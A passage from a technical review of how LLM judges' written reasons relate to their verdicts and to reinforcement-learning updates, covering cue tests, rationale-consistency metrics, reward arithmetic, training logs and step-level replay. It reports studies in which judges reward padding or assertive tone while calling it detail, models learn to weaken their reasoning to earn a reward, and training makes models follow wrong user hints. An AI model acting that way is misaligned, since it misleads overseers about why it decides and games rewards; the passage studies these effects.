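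Reveal-After raises a similar problem. The plain judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts once they saw the Truth labels, and Tapwal and colleagues attribute this to the labels. But Mistral chose summary 1 every time under both Flip and Truth. A judge that was only following the labels would have had no reason to revise, yet Mistral revised 76% of its verdicts. Perhaps small models change their answer whenever they are shown a correction, whatever it contains.

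Tapwal and colleagues also looked at cases where the verdict stayed the same under Flip and asked whether the explanation changed. They turn each explanation into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and compute

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(e_{\text{Flip}}, e_{\text{Blind}})}{2}.$$

The measure is 0 for identical explanations and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. The average was between 0.75 and 0.81 for every judge, which Tapwal and colleagues interpret as substantial rewriting. But by the formula, 0.75 means a cosine of −0.5, so the vectors for the two explanations would have to be 120 degrees apart. That is very unlikely for two short comments on the same pair of summaries, and in the paper's later experiments the measure never exceeds 0.28. Either this experiment used a different measure from the one in the formula or something went wrong.

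A second measure is whether the explanation is closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. Mistral's explanations were closer to the description of the favoured label about 43% of the time, Llama's 25% to 35% and the other judges' 0% to 10%. It is hard to say whether 43% is high without the same measurement on explanations written under Blind.

The clearest results on explanations come from tests in which Tapwal and colleagues either padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more assertive tone without changing the facts. Either change moved 4% to 11% of the plain judges' verdicts towards the altered summary. Between 30% and 55% of the judges' explanations cited a strength that matched the padding, and 48% to 67% cited one that matched the tone. So a judge may reward length and call it "detail", or reward confidence and call it "precision".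 The explanation then refers to the feature that influenced the verdict but describes it as a virtue, which is a subtler fault than leaving it out.

The padding changed more verdicts, 9% to 14%, when the prompt asked the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The share of explanations matching the padding also rose, to between 48% and 70%. For these judges, a more structured reason was less trustworthy, contrary to what a developer might expect.

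### Fixing the evidence before the score

Tapwal and colleagues' remedy is *Proof-Before-Preference*. The judge first writes notes on each summary for each of the four criteria, quoting supporting passages, and gives no verdict. In the next turn, with the notes locked, the judge uses only the notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, then adds up the scores to get a verdict.

This made the verdicts much steadier. Under Truth, Flip and Placebo, the split between the two summaries stayed within about a percentage point of the Blind result. After seeing the labels, the judges revised 5% to 22% of their verdicts. Padding and assertive tone changed at most 2%.

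Much of the steadiness comes from ties, which made up 816 to 937 of every 1,000 verdicts. The two human readers confirmed that a tie is usually the right answer for these pairs, and labels can hardly change it. In a separate test with pairs of clearly unequal quality, the judges almost always preferred language-model summaries to older extractive ones, but the results aren't broken down by prompt, so it is unclear whether a judge that locks its notes still detects a real difference. This would matter a lot in training, because a judge that calls nearly everything a tie provides hardly any signal.

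Writing the notes before the scores doesn't prove that the notes produced the scores. The judge can see the labels while it writes the notes, so a label could shape the notes, and the original texts may still influence the scores in the second turn. One could test this by altering a locked note, such as by turning a complaint about a missing fact into praise, and checking whether the completeness score rises. Tapwal and colleagues didn't run this test. No experiment is needed to make the total follow exactly from the individual scores, because a program could add them up instead of the judge.

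In another test, the two summaries were identical but had different labels, and the judges rated them as tied in 976 to 987 of 1,000 comparisons. The labels seem to sway these judges only when the summaries differ, even trivially.

The experiments cover only summarisation, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds. Shifts from 550 to 1,000 are convincing without an interval, but the small differences between prompts and models are not. The measures of explanations, which depend on the embedding model that scores them, also need intervals.

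### Replacing the reason

*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) comes closest to testing an edited reason. It studies a judge that reasons in a sequence of compressed vectors instead of words, to save computation. For 398 pairs of answers, the researchers changed one criterion in the judge's rubric to favour a particular answer. They let the judge reason under the changed rubric, then gave that reasoning to the judge under the original rubric.

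The prompt was the same as before, and only the reasoning differed. By the end of the reasoning, the judge's preference had moved towards the favoured answer by an average of 2.75 log-odds, which would take an undecided judge from 50% to about 94%. When the judge both reasoned and decided under the changed rubric, the shift was 4.58 log-odds, or from 50% to about 99%. Supplying only the first part of the reasoning had little effect, but the effect grew as the judge received more of it.

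This is good evidence that what a judge works out before its verdict can decide the verdict. But nobody can read these vectors, so they can't be assessed as faithful or unfaithful explanations. The same exchange would be straightforward with written critiques. A researcher could have the judge write a critique under one rubric, paste it in under another, and check whether the score follows the pasted critique. If the score stays where the judge would have put it anyway, the text does not affect the score.

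Deleting part of the reason is a simpler test, but a poor one. *CRoS* (2026), which is about reasoning in general and not about judges, explains that cutting a passage removes its information along with its contribution to the argument. Models that earn a reward when their answer changes after a cut can learn to put less useful information in their reasoning, so that the answer becomes a guess and changes wherever the cut falls. Rewarding models for changing their answer after someone inserts mistakes reduced exploration and self-correction. Mendi and Bent's bonus for dependence on reasoning had a loophole similar to the one for cuts.

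Researchers can also edit the judge's internal state instead of its text. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) did this with 41 open-weight judges, and also measured how much information in the judges' activations is not reflected in their verdicts. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time, and still 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features.

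These experiments didn't involve written reasons, but the gap suggests how a judge could give a true reason that had little effect on its choice. The judge may pick the longer answer because it is longer, while its activations also contain an accurate assessment of the content. It could then base a written justification on that assessment.

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that information can be decoded from a judge's activations, that editing those activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They establish the first two. Editing activations could reverse a verdict from a little over halfway through the network, well before the verdict could be read directly, at about nine-tenths of the way through. They don't claim that the judge used the information, but a written reason is faithful only if the judge used the facts it mentions.

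Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that a common method for estimating which network components matter agreed only weakly with what happened when they intervened, with a correlation of 0.31. That is a reason not to rely on such estimates alone to identify the cause.

### Guessing the verdict from the reason

If a reason determined the score, a reader should be able to work out the score from the reason. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) checks this for models that decide whether a program meets its requirements. GPT-4o judged whether each explanation agreed with its verdict. On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o's own explanations contradicted the verdict, or were too unclear to tell, in 11 cases when the prompt asked for a verdict and an explanation, and in 17 under a fuller prompt. For Mistral-Small on the QuixBugs benchmark, the number rose from 2 to 18 between the same two prompts.

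If a model reviewing code explains why the code is correct and then rejects it, the explanation as a reader would understand it can't be what led to the rejection. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the explanation led to the verdict. When the model writes the verdict first, it can write an explanation to match, so the two will agree whatever the true cause was.

The test is also imprecise for numerical scores. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a second model to check whether a judge's explanation supports its score from 0 to 10. The second model's instructions allow small variations in how the judge turns partial success into a number. That is reasonable, since a written explanation can't distinguish a 6 from a 7. But in a group of similar rollouts, that one-point difference may determine whether training encourages or discourages a rollout, and the explanation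 doesn't account for it.

### Giving the reasons a person would give

The largest effort to assess judges' reasons compares them with human ones. MetaJudge, the framework in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, starts from pairs of responses for which experts stated a preference and explained it. GPT-5 splits each explanation into separate points, keeping those that refer to concrete evidence and dropping general remarks. The judge under test lists five reasons and then gives its verdict. Another model matches the two lists, and each of the judge's reasons may match at most one human point, so a single vague reason can't count several times. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of human points that the judge recovers:

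$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|},$$

where $S^{(k)}$ is the total of the best possible matching for pair $k$ and $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human points.

In one pair, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, conveying the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. Response A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit. Response B keeps within the limit but omits "in advance". The experts preferred B, as did o3 and o3-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models. o3's explanation included three of the experts' four points, among them the missing name and the broken limit, while o3-mini's included none. o3-mini's explanation cited B's emoji, its clear labels and the words "Under 100 Characters" in a heading, without checking any lengths.

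Among the 19 models, o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two chose the right response about equally often. Even the best models recovered only about 0.4 of the points humans listed. This result would be easier to interpret if we knew how many of one expert's points a second expert would list, because people who agree on a verdict often give different reasons for it.

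The researchers then trained judges on the product of two rewards,

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}},$$

so that good reasons earn nothing without the right verdict. $R_{\text{rationale}}$ also depends on the order of the list. If the human list has four points and the judge matches two of them with its first and third reasons, it earns $(1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. If the matches come fourth and fifth, it earns $(1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16$.

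Training with the product reward raised consistency from 25% to 37%, while rewarding the verdict alone lowered it to 21%. With the verdict-only reward, the share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The product reward cut that share to almost zero. Most of the improvement in consistency didn't carry over to a new kind of task. On creative writing, which other annotators had labelled, the product reward raised consistency only from 23.9% to 25.3%.

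Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a right verdict comes with a flawed critique. In pairwise judging, they put the rate at 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model trained as a judge. In one example, the judge rightly prefers the first of two answers on the French Revolution, but says that both are factually correct and that the first is better structured. A human critic had found historical errors in the second. In solutions to mathematics problems, the researchers very rarely found right answers with invalid working.

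They explain the difference by the number of possible answers. Suppose a model finds the real reason in a share $q$ of cases and otherwise guesses among $k$ options. The share of its right answers that are guesses is

$$\frac{(1-q)/k}{q + (1-q)/k}.$$

With $q = 0.5$, a third of the right answers are guesses when there are two options, and about one in a thousand are when there are a thousand options. For this reason, people who train models on mathematics often drop multiple-choice questions or turn them into open ones, but a judge that compares two responses can't avoid having two options.

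The arithmetic is sound, but part of the measured gap may come from how the two tasks were graded. For mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the working against a reference solution. For judging, it compared the critique with a human one, so a judge that found a real flaw the human hadn't mentioned would count as wrong. Wang and colleagues relied on human critiques because models are evidently poor at telling good critiques from bad ones without them. On 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand, Gemini was right 73% of the time when asked directly whether the critique was correct, and 92% of the time when it compared the main points with a human critique. GPT-4o-mini was right only 27% of the time when asked directly.

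### Why agreement is not faithfulness

All this measures whether a judge gives good reasons, not whether those reasons decided its verdict. In the Tips example, a judge might list the missing name and the broken limit but choose whichever response looks tidier. Testing for this would mean tidying A without fixing its faults and seeing whether the verdict changes, which none of the agreement scores do.

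MetaJudge provides direct, though accidental, evidence that a judge can learn to produce good reasons that don't decide its verdict. When the judge was rewarded only for matching the human reasons, it began to give verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. The paper treats this as a technical failure and the motive for multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict. The combined reward trains the judge to get both right together, which is what a developer wants, but both can be right without the reasons determining the verdict.

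A poor judgement can also come with a faithful explanation, which is easier to overlook. o3-mini wrote that it preferred response B for its emoji, its labels and a heading that mentioned the limit. Those features may well have decided its verdict. If so, its explanation was faithful, and its zero for consistency reflects poor judgement. A developer could learn more from that explanation than from a polished one, because it shows that a heading can sway this judge whether or not the heading is true. Judging B again without the heading and emoji would show whether the explanation was faithful.

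*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses the term "deceptive alignment" for right verdicts with wrong reasons. This is misleading because in AI safety the term usually refers to a model that has other goals but behaves well during training to avoid being changed. Nothing in the experiments suggests that o3-mini had a hidden goal or concealed anything. Wang and colleagues describe much the same finding as "outcome-process inconsistency", a term that implies less.

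### Judges that score steps

All of these experiments used judges that assess whole answers, mostly in pairs. No published experiment seems to have swapped a cue or edited a reason for a judge that scores individual steps during training, so the following points about step judges are extrapolations. Biases from labels and positions should carry over less, because a judge that reads one step at a time has no second answer to compare. On two tasks where judges scored single answers against a rubric, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that reading the activations had no advantage over the judges' own scores. Length and assertive tone could affect step judges as much as they affect judges of whole answers.

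*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that step judges often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong, whether or not they write an evaluation first. The paper attributes this partly to judges learning to expect correct steps, which outnumber wrong ones in the training data because even a failed solution usually contains many of them before its first decisive mistake. In the bridge search, such a judge would rate the careful work on the father's records as correct, and its written reason might faithfully report that judgment.

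Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, come closest to training the reasons of a step judge. Their model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solves mathematics problems and judges its own work as it goes. After each step it writes a short justification and then a 1 or a 0. It first learned the format from about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. In reinforcement learning, the reward specific to the critiques is

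$$R_{\text{crit}} = \mathbb{1}[s_T = z],$$

where $s_T$ is the model's label for its final answer and $z$ is whether the answer is in fact correct. The resulting advantage applies equally to every critique in the solution. If the model wrongly approves step 3 but correctly rejects its final answer, training reinforces the approval too, along with whatever justification came with it.

This crude signal still improved the model's labels on intermediate steps, which the reward never checked. The model caught 57.3% of wrong steps, compared with 31.6% after the same training without the critique reward, but it accepted 85.1% of correct steps instead of 93.9%. Part of the gain came from flagging more steps overall. The model flagged 11% of steps before reinforcement learning and 23% afterwards, when about 19% were wrong. GPT-5-mini supplied the reference labels, and it agreed with a stronger model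 on 88% of steps in the set where Xu and colleagues checked.

The result counts against the strongest form of the sceptics' argument, because rewarding only the last label improved the earlier ones. It doesn't extend to the written justifications, because Xu and colleagues scored only the one-or-zero labels and present the justifications only through examples. In one example, the model correctly explains that an earlier step misread a condition of the problem. In another, it approves a conversion of 3 megaparsecs into 3,000 parsecs, which is too small by a factor of a thousand.

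The critiques also seem to help little with solving the problems. The model found the right answer 48.4% of the time when it wrote them and 48.5% when the prompt told it to leave them out, and using them as a reward for each step brought no robust gain. These results don't show whether a justification determines the label that follows it. But the model and the judge in *ScalePRM* (2025) both write a justification for each step before labeling it, so an experimenter could stop either one after a single justification, rewrite it to say the opposite and see whether the label changes.

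## Does the score described in the text reach the model's update?

Even if a written reason determined the judge's score, it explains only the score. Before the update, a program averages, weights, normalises and clips numbers, so training can discourage a step even when the judge rightly called it helpful and gave a faithful reason.

### Reading a number from the judge

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JoyInside-VLM-Agent*, train a model to control robots and smart toys. One of their judges reads the task and the agent's reasoning up to a given step, writes a rationale that names any errors, and then grades the step A, B, C or D. The grade itself isn't the reward. The program takes the probabilities that the judge assigns to the four letters and computes

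$$r = 1 \cdot p_A + \tfrac{2}{3}\, p_B + \tfrac{1}{3}\, p_C + 0 \cdot p_D.$$

If the judge gives grades A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the most likely grade is A. An A on its own would be worth 1, but the reward is 0.63. A step that the judge almost certainly grades B earns about 0.67, which is more than the step whose most likely grade is A.

The average is useful because it keeps the judge's uncertainty, which rounding would discard. The judge writes the rationale first, and the rationale can influence the probabilities. But the judge can write three sentences praising a step without mentioning a one-in-five chance that it deserved a D.

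### From a step's score to a rollout's reward

The program then averages the step scores over the whole rollout, so each score affects all the steps equally. In a rollout of ten steps, cutting the score of step 3 from 1 to 0 lowers the average by 0.1. The average has a weight of 0.4 in the reward, so the reward falls by 0.04 for all ten steps. The judge gives reasons for individual steps, but the credit is as uniform as it would be with a single reward at the end.

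The other 0.6 of the weight is split equally between a ranking of the rollouts by several judges and a score for how well the agent's list of pending tasks fits the user's request. The program then multiplies the mixture by a format factor between 0.05 and 1 and a length factor between 0.1 and 1. A rollout with a content score of 0.64 and a length factor of 0.5 ends up with 0.32. One with a content score of 0.40 and no penalties stays at 0.40, so training favors the rollout that the judges rated lower.

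If the request to the step judge fails, the program assigns a content score of 0.1 without any judgement of the step. Li, Wang and colleagues describe this as a rule of the implementation and not a verdict on quality, but the score enters the comparison within the group like any other. When the other rollouts earn 0.5, training discourages this one because a request failed. Conversely, if every rollout in a group breaks a hard rule, the program skips the update, and any reasons the judge wrote for those steps have no effect on training.

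After comparing the eight rollouts in a group, the program scales the advantage $A_i$ separately for each token:

$$\hat{A}_{i,n} = A_i \left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\, \text{clip}(w_{i,n},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\right].$$

The factor $w_{i,n}$ compares the probability of token $n$ under the acting model with its probability under a model that can see a reference answer. With $\lambda = 0.5$, as in the experiments, and a limit $\epsilon$ of, say, 0.2, the multiplier stays between 0.9 and 1.1, so it can't change the sign of the signal.

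Two models receive the reference answer, and the program chooses between their estimates partly by comparing them with medians over the whole batch. The same token in the same rollout can therefore get a different signal if the rest of the batch changes, and a reader couldn't tell this from what the judge wrote about the step.

### A helpful step that training discourages

Other methods keep a separate signal for each step and add it to the signal from the outcome. Consider four rollouts that earn 1, 1, 1 and 0. Under GRPO's normalisation the failed rollout has an advantage of −1.73. A judge marks one of its steps as helpful, which counts as 1, and the step scores in the group have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The step's own signal is $(1 - 0.8)/0.4 = +0.5$. If the program adds it with a weight of 0.5, the applied signal is

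$$-1.73 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = -1.48.$$

Training makes the step less likely even though the judge labeled it helpful. The judge's text could be accurate and faithful to the score of 1 without indicating this.

Because 80% of the steps in this group are helpful, a helpful label scores only +0.5, and the program would need a weight above 3.46 to make the step's total positive. An unhelpful label is rarer and scores −2, four times the size. In a successful rollout, whose advantage is +0.58, an unhelpful step gets $0.58 - 1 = -0.42$. So with these settings the judge's label can reverse the sign of a step's total in a successful rollout but not in a failed one, though the prompt's designers may not have intended this.

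If the judge marks every step in the group as helpful, or every step as unhelpful, each score equals the mean and the step signal is zero. Zhang and colleagues' *CriticSearch* instead divides a total of 1 among the Good searches, so four Good searches get +0.25 each before mixing. The sentence "all four searches were useful" would therefore accompany a positive signal in *CriticSearch* but a zero signal under the first rule.

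### What a baseline leaves unchanged

Subtracting an average can also reverse the order of two scores. Take a step with a score of 0.8 in a situation where the average is 0.9, and another with 0.3 where the average is 0.1. After subtraction they have −0.1 and +0.2. This looks like tampering with the judge's assessment, but over many rollouts it doesn't change the gradient, provided that the baseline $b(s)$ doesn't depend on the action:

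$$\mathbb{E}\left[b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so pushing every action up by the same amount cancels out. The baseline does change how much the gradient varies from one batch to the next.

The sign of a single signal therefore doesn't reliably show whether training made an action more or less likely. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.4. Without a baseline, both signals are positive, but the model can't make both actions more likely, so over many rollouts the first becomes more likely and the second less. With a baseline of 0.7, the signals are +0.3 and −0.3, and the average effect is the same. We can safely read a positive signal as "training encouraged this step" only if the baseline is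 close to what the alternatives would have earned.

GRPO has this property only approximately. Its group average includes the rollout's own reward, which shrinks the expected gradient by a quarter in a group of four but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the direction, because it gives relatively more weight to questions on which the rewards differ little.

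*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) subtracts another score from the same solution, which isn't a baseline in this sense. A judge compares successively longer parts of a mathematical solution with a reference solution and scores each part from 1 to 5, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. A segment's advantage is the change in score it brings, $s_t - s_{t-1}$. The first segment has no predecessor, so its advantage is $s_1 - s_T$, where $s_T$ is the score of the complete solution.

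For a solution whose scores rise from 0.5 to 0.75, stay there, and end at 1, the four advantages are −0.5, +0.25, 0 and +0.25. The opening, which the judge rated 3 out of 5, receives the only penalty, even though everything after it went well. If the scores had instead fallen to 0, the same opening would have received +0.5. Xiang and colleagues subtract the final score from the first to keep the first segment on the same scale as the later ones. They also write that process rewards should favour early decisions that predict success, but their formula does the opposite for the first segment. Because the opening influences the final score, the effect doesn't cancel out over many rollouts.

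A training signal can be useful even if its written description is wrong. ExpRL, one version of which scores only whole solutions, prepared a model for later training better than imitating the reference solutions did.

### Clipping, drift and length

GRPO and PPO usually reuse a batch of rollouts for several updates, and clipping limits how far these can go. Let $w$ be a token's probability now divided by its probability when the model generated it. The objective for the token is

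$$\min\left(w A,\ \text{clip}(w,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the advantage of −1.48 from the example, training lowers the token's probability until $w$ reaches 0.8. Below that, the second term is smaller and constant, so the token's gradient is zero. If updates on other tokens have made this one more likely, say $w = 1.3$, the clip doesn't apply and training still lowers its probability. The log may show −1.48 every time the program uses the token, even in updates where the number has no effect.

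Many developers also penalise the model for drifting from a *reference model*, usually a copy from before this stage of training. In its plainest form, the penalty changes the signal for a sampled token to

$$A - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ sets its strength. If the model has become 20 times as likely as the reference to produce a token, the logarithm is about 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of +0.2 becomes −0.1, and training makes the token less likely for a reason that has nothing to do with how good the step was. *CriticSearch* and ExpRL both include such a penalty, while Li, Wang and colleagues switched theirs off.

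Zhang and colleagues update the model only on tokens it wrote, which excludes the text that the search engine returns. A critic may label a search Good because the page it found named the engineer, but the update applies only to the model's own reasoning and query.

Their written objective also sums over the tokens of a rollout, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues average over them. With averaging, a token with an advantage of −1.48 counts a tenth as much in a 2,000-token answer as in a 200-token one. If a judge wrote the same criticism of the same sentence in both answers, the update would change the sentence's probability far more in the short answer.

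### Rebuilding the signal from a log

If a developer keeps only the judge's text and score, none of these operations can be reversed. To rebuild the applied signal for a token, a training log has to contain:

- the judge's exact input, its full output and the probabilities behind its score, along with the version of the judge;
- every other part of the reward, its weight, and a note of any missing score, failed request or fallback value;
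- the rewards and step scores of all the other rollouts in the group, and any statistics taken over the whole batch;
- the boundaries of each step, the tokens that the program excluded and the rule for averaging over the rest;
- each token's probability when the model generated it, at each later update and under the reference model, with the limits for clipping and the strength of the penalty;
- the number that the program finally used.

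The last item makes it possible to check the record. A second program can recompute the signal from the other entries and compare the result with the recorded value, much as VICT confirms that its atoms reproduce the verifier's score before using them. A mismatch would show that an operation was missing from the record.

Storage is hardly an obstacle. The final training stage of *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* used 1,024 responses of at most 2,048 tokens in each of 350 steps, for a total of up to 734 million tokens. Storing one four-byte number per token would take at most about 3 gigabytes, and even a dozen numbers per token would fit on a cheap memory card.

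With such a log, a viewing tool could show the arithmetic beside the judge's reason: outcome −1.73, helpful step +0.25, total −1.48. Someone reading "this step found the right archive" would then see that training discouraged the step because the negative outcome term outweighed the step's credit.

### From the signal to behaviour

A correctly rebuilt signal of −1.48 doesn't settle whether the model will take the step less often. All its outputs depend on the same parameters, so an update on one rollout also changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how models in training collapse onto a single strategy, derives an equation for this. In simplified form, the probability of rollout $\tau_i$ changes by

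$$\Delta \pi(\tau_i) \approx \eta\, \pi(\tau_i) \sum_j \pi(\tau_j)\, K_{ij}\, A_j.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_j$ is the advantage of rollout $j$, and $K_{ij}$ measures how strongly an update on rollout $j$ carries over to rollout $i$. Rollout $i$'s own advantage, $A_i$, is only one term in the sum.

In the invented example, suppose the helpful step appears word for word in all four rollouts, in the same context, and the rollouts are equally long. The step receives −1.48 in the failed rollout and $0.58 + 0.25 = +0.83$ in each of the three successes, a total of about +1. The total is positive because the outcome signals cancel and the contributions from the four helpful labels remain. Training as a whole therefore makes the step more common, even though the log entry for the failed rollout correctly records that the step was discouraged there.

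Questions about behaviour therefore need a larger unit than the step. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, uses the *trait* as its unit and examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that drive these changes. The researchers report that they verified the framework on several training pipelines. They want to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can remove the cause, and to replace today's mostly qualitative arguments with comparable measurements.

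A separate paper from the University of Cambridge sets out one way to do the accounting. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give every pair of a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$ a trait score $s(x,a)$, for example 1 if the answer follows a user's hint and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T$ is the average score over everything the model might write. An update multiplies the probability of each pair by a ratio $\omega$, and the level changes by

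$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s].$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price derived in 1970 to describe natural selection. The first term, *selection*, is positive if the update makes answers with the trait more likely. The second, *transmission*, measures changes in the score of the same answer, and is zero if the score depends only on the text.

For instance, suppose a model gives four answers with equal probability, and the first two have a long preamble. If an update multiplies the four probabilities by 1.3, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.6, the share of answers with a long preamble rises from 50% to 60%, and the covariance between these ratios and having a long preamble is 0.10. Because the ratios include the combined effects of mixing, normalising, clipping and drift penalties, nobody has to reconstruct these to measure what the update did, but the covariance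 alone can't identify which of them was responsible.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer suggested by another person. The suggestions were correct 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure how much the suggestions influenced the model, they asked each of 512 other questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time, and compared how often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it and when it didn't. Models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion.

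An explanation of each reward in that training would have read "the answer was correct". This would have been true and completely faithful, because the reward depended on nothing else. A developer could have read every explanation without finding any mention of the habit the model was acquiring. The trait measurement found the habit because it compares the whole population of answers before and after an update.

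The equation's estimates closely matched the changes that the researchers measured directly. The equation follows from the definitions, so it has to hold if the samples are large enough. The match therefore shows only that a few hundred questions give a usable estimate for a small model. The equation can't predict an update in advance, because calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does attempt a forecast. If a behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of rollouts, and its rewards lie $g$ standard deviations above those of the alternatives in the same group, its log-odds $L$ change at a rate of

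$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2 \kappa \eta\, g\, p\,(1-p),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\kappa$ a constant. A behaviour in half of all rollouts spreads about 25 times as fast as one in 1% of them with the same advantage, and one that never occurs can't spread at all. Using only measurements from before reinforcement learning, the equation predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

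Both approaches require someone to think of the trait first and find a way to score it, a weakness they share with tests that plant a cue. They also don't show whether a particular step deserved its credit. But a developer can use them to test whether the model learned the lesson in a judge's reason. For step 3 of the bridge search, a developer could score rollouts before and after the update for how often the model checks whom a page is about and how often it opens biographies. If it opens fewer biographies but doesn't check more often whom a page is about, it has learned to avoid biographies, regardless of the judge's reason.

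## Did the credited step make the difference?

Training can follow a judge's score exactly and still reward the wrong step. Whether a step deserved its credit depends on what would have happened without it. The most direct way to find out is *replay*, which means rerunning the rollout from that point with a different action. Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, used replay to check two kinds of step score, one of them from a judge. (The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, which proposed comparisons of this sort, is by a different Zhang.)

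For each turn $t$, Haiyue Zhang took the agent's actual action $a_t$ and four alternatives, $a_{t,1}$ to $a_{t,4}$, and computed the contrast

$$A_t = p_t(a_t) - \frac{1}{4} \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_t(a_{t,k}),$$

where $p_t(a)$ is the chance of success if the agent takes action $a$ and the same model then carries on. A positive contrast means that the actual action did better than the average alternative.

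In the bridge search, opening the father's biography at step 3 leads to success 5% of the time. Suppose the alternatives, with their success rates, are opening the son's biography (65%), searching again with the bridge's opening date (45%), looking in a local archive (30%) and answering at once (0%). These rates average 35%, so the contrast with the average is −0.30, half the size of the contrast with the son's biography alone (−0.60).

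The program also has to repeat the original action, because a language model's continuations vary and an action that led to failure once might succeed on another try. If an experimenter treated the original failure as a 0% success rate, any alternative could look better just because the model had another try at the task.

### How reliable is replay?

Haiyue Zhang tested whether replay gives the same results when repeated, using ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent. The test used four turns from each of 43 rollouts, 172 turns in all. For each turn, a program ran 16 continuations after each of the five actions, then repeated this with new random seeds. The two sets of results contain 27,520 continuations in total. If 16 continuations were enough to measure a step's effect precisely, the two sets would agree.

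How well they agree depends on the measure. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.736. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the turns, was 0.330. Both were 0.236 when the first bank had one continuation per action instead of 16.

A likely reason is that a few turns with large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation, while the Spearman correlation also depends on the order of the many turns whose effects are nearly equal. In the bridge search, 16 continuations would easily separate step 3 from the rest, but steps 4 to 9 make almost no difference, so their ranking would be random. At a true success rate of 50%, the rate measured from 16 continuations has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, which is larger than the effect of most ordinary steps.

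The individual measurements were imprecise, and only 3 of the 172 contrasts in the second bank were clearly different from zero. The order was steadier within single rollouts, where the median Spearman correlation was 0.6, but that median leaves out 14 of the 43 rollouts because their correlation was undefined. The overall correlation of 0.330 is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.134 to 0.517. A developer could use replay like this to find a step with a large effect, but not to rank ten steps.

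Replay gave even less information about coding agents. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search a code repository for the files that need changing. They ran eight continuations from each of 190 points in the agents' rollouts and measured what share of the right files the agent found. Only 5.3% of the step effects were statistically significant at the usual threshold, about as many as chance would produce, and none were significant after a correction for the number of tests. The spread in results between continuations depended mainly on the task and hardly at all on where in the rollout they began. The paper concludes that nobody can measure the effects of single steps in this setting with a reasonable amount of compute, so some steps may still have mattered.

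A simulation with planted causes avoids the problem, because the experimenter knows the right answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) validates its replay method this way. Such a test can show that a method's calculations are correct, but not how many continuations a real task needs.

### Do the scores agree with replay?

The first scores in Haiyue Zhang's audit came from a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters, which rated each turn −1, 0 or 1. The second came from a version of HCAPO, a method that assigns credit without a judge's verdict. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, base it on how much more likely an action becomes once the model knows how the rollout ended:

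$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, s_{\text{final}})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad Q_t = \rho_t\, \gamma^{T-t} R.$$

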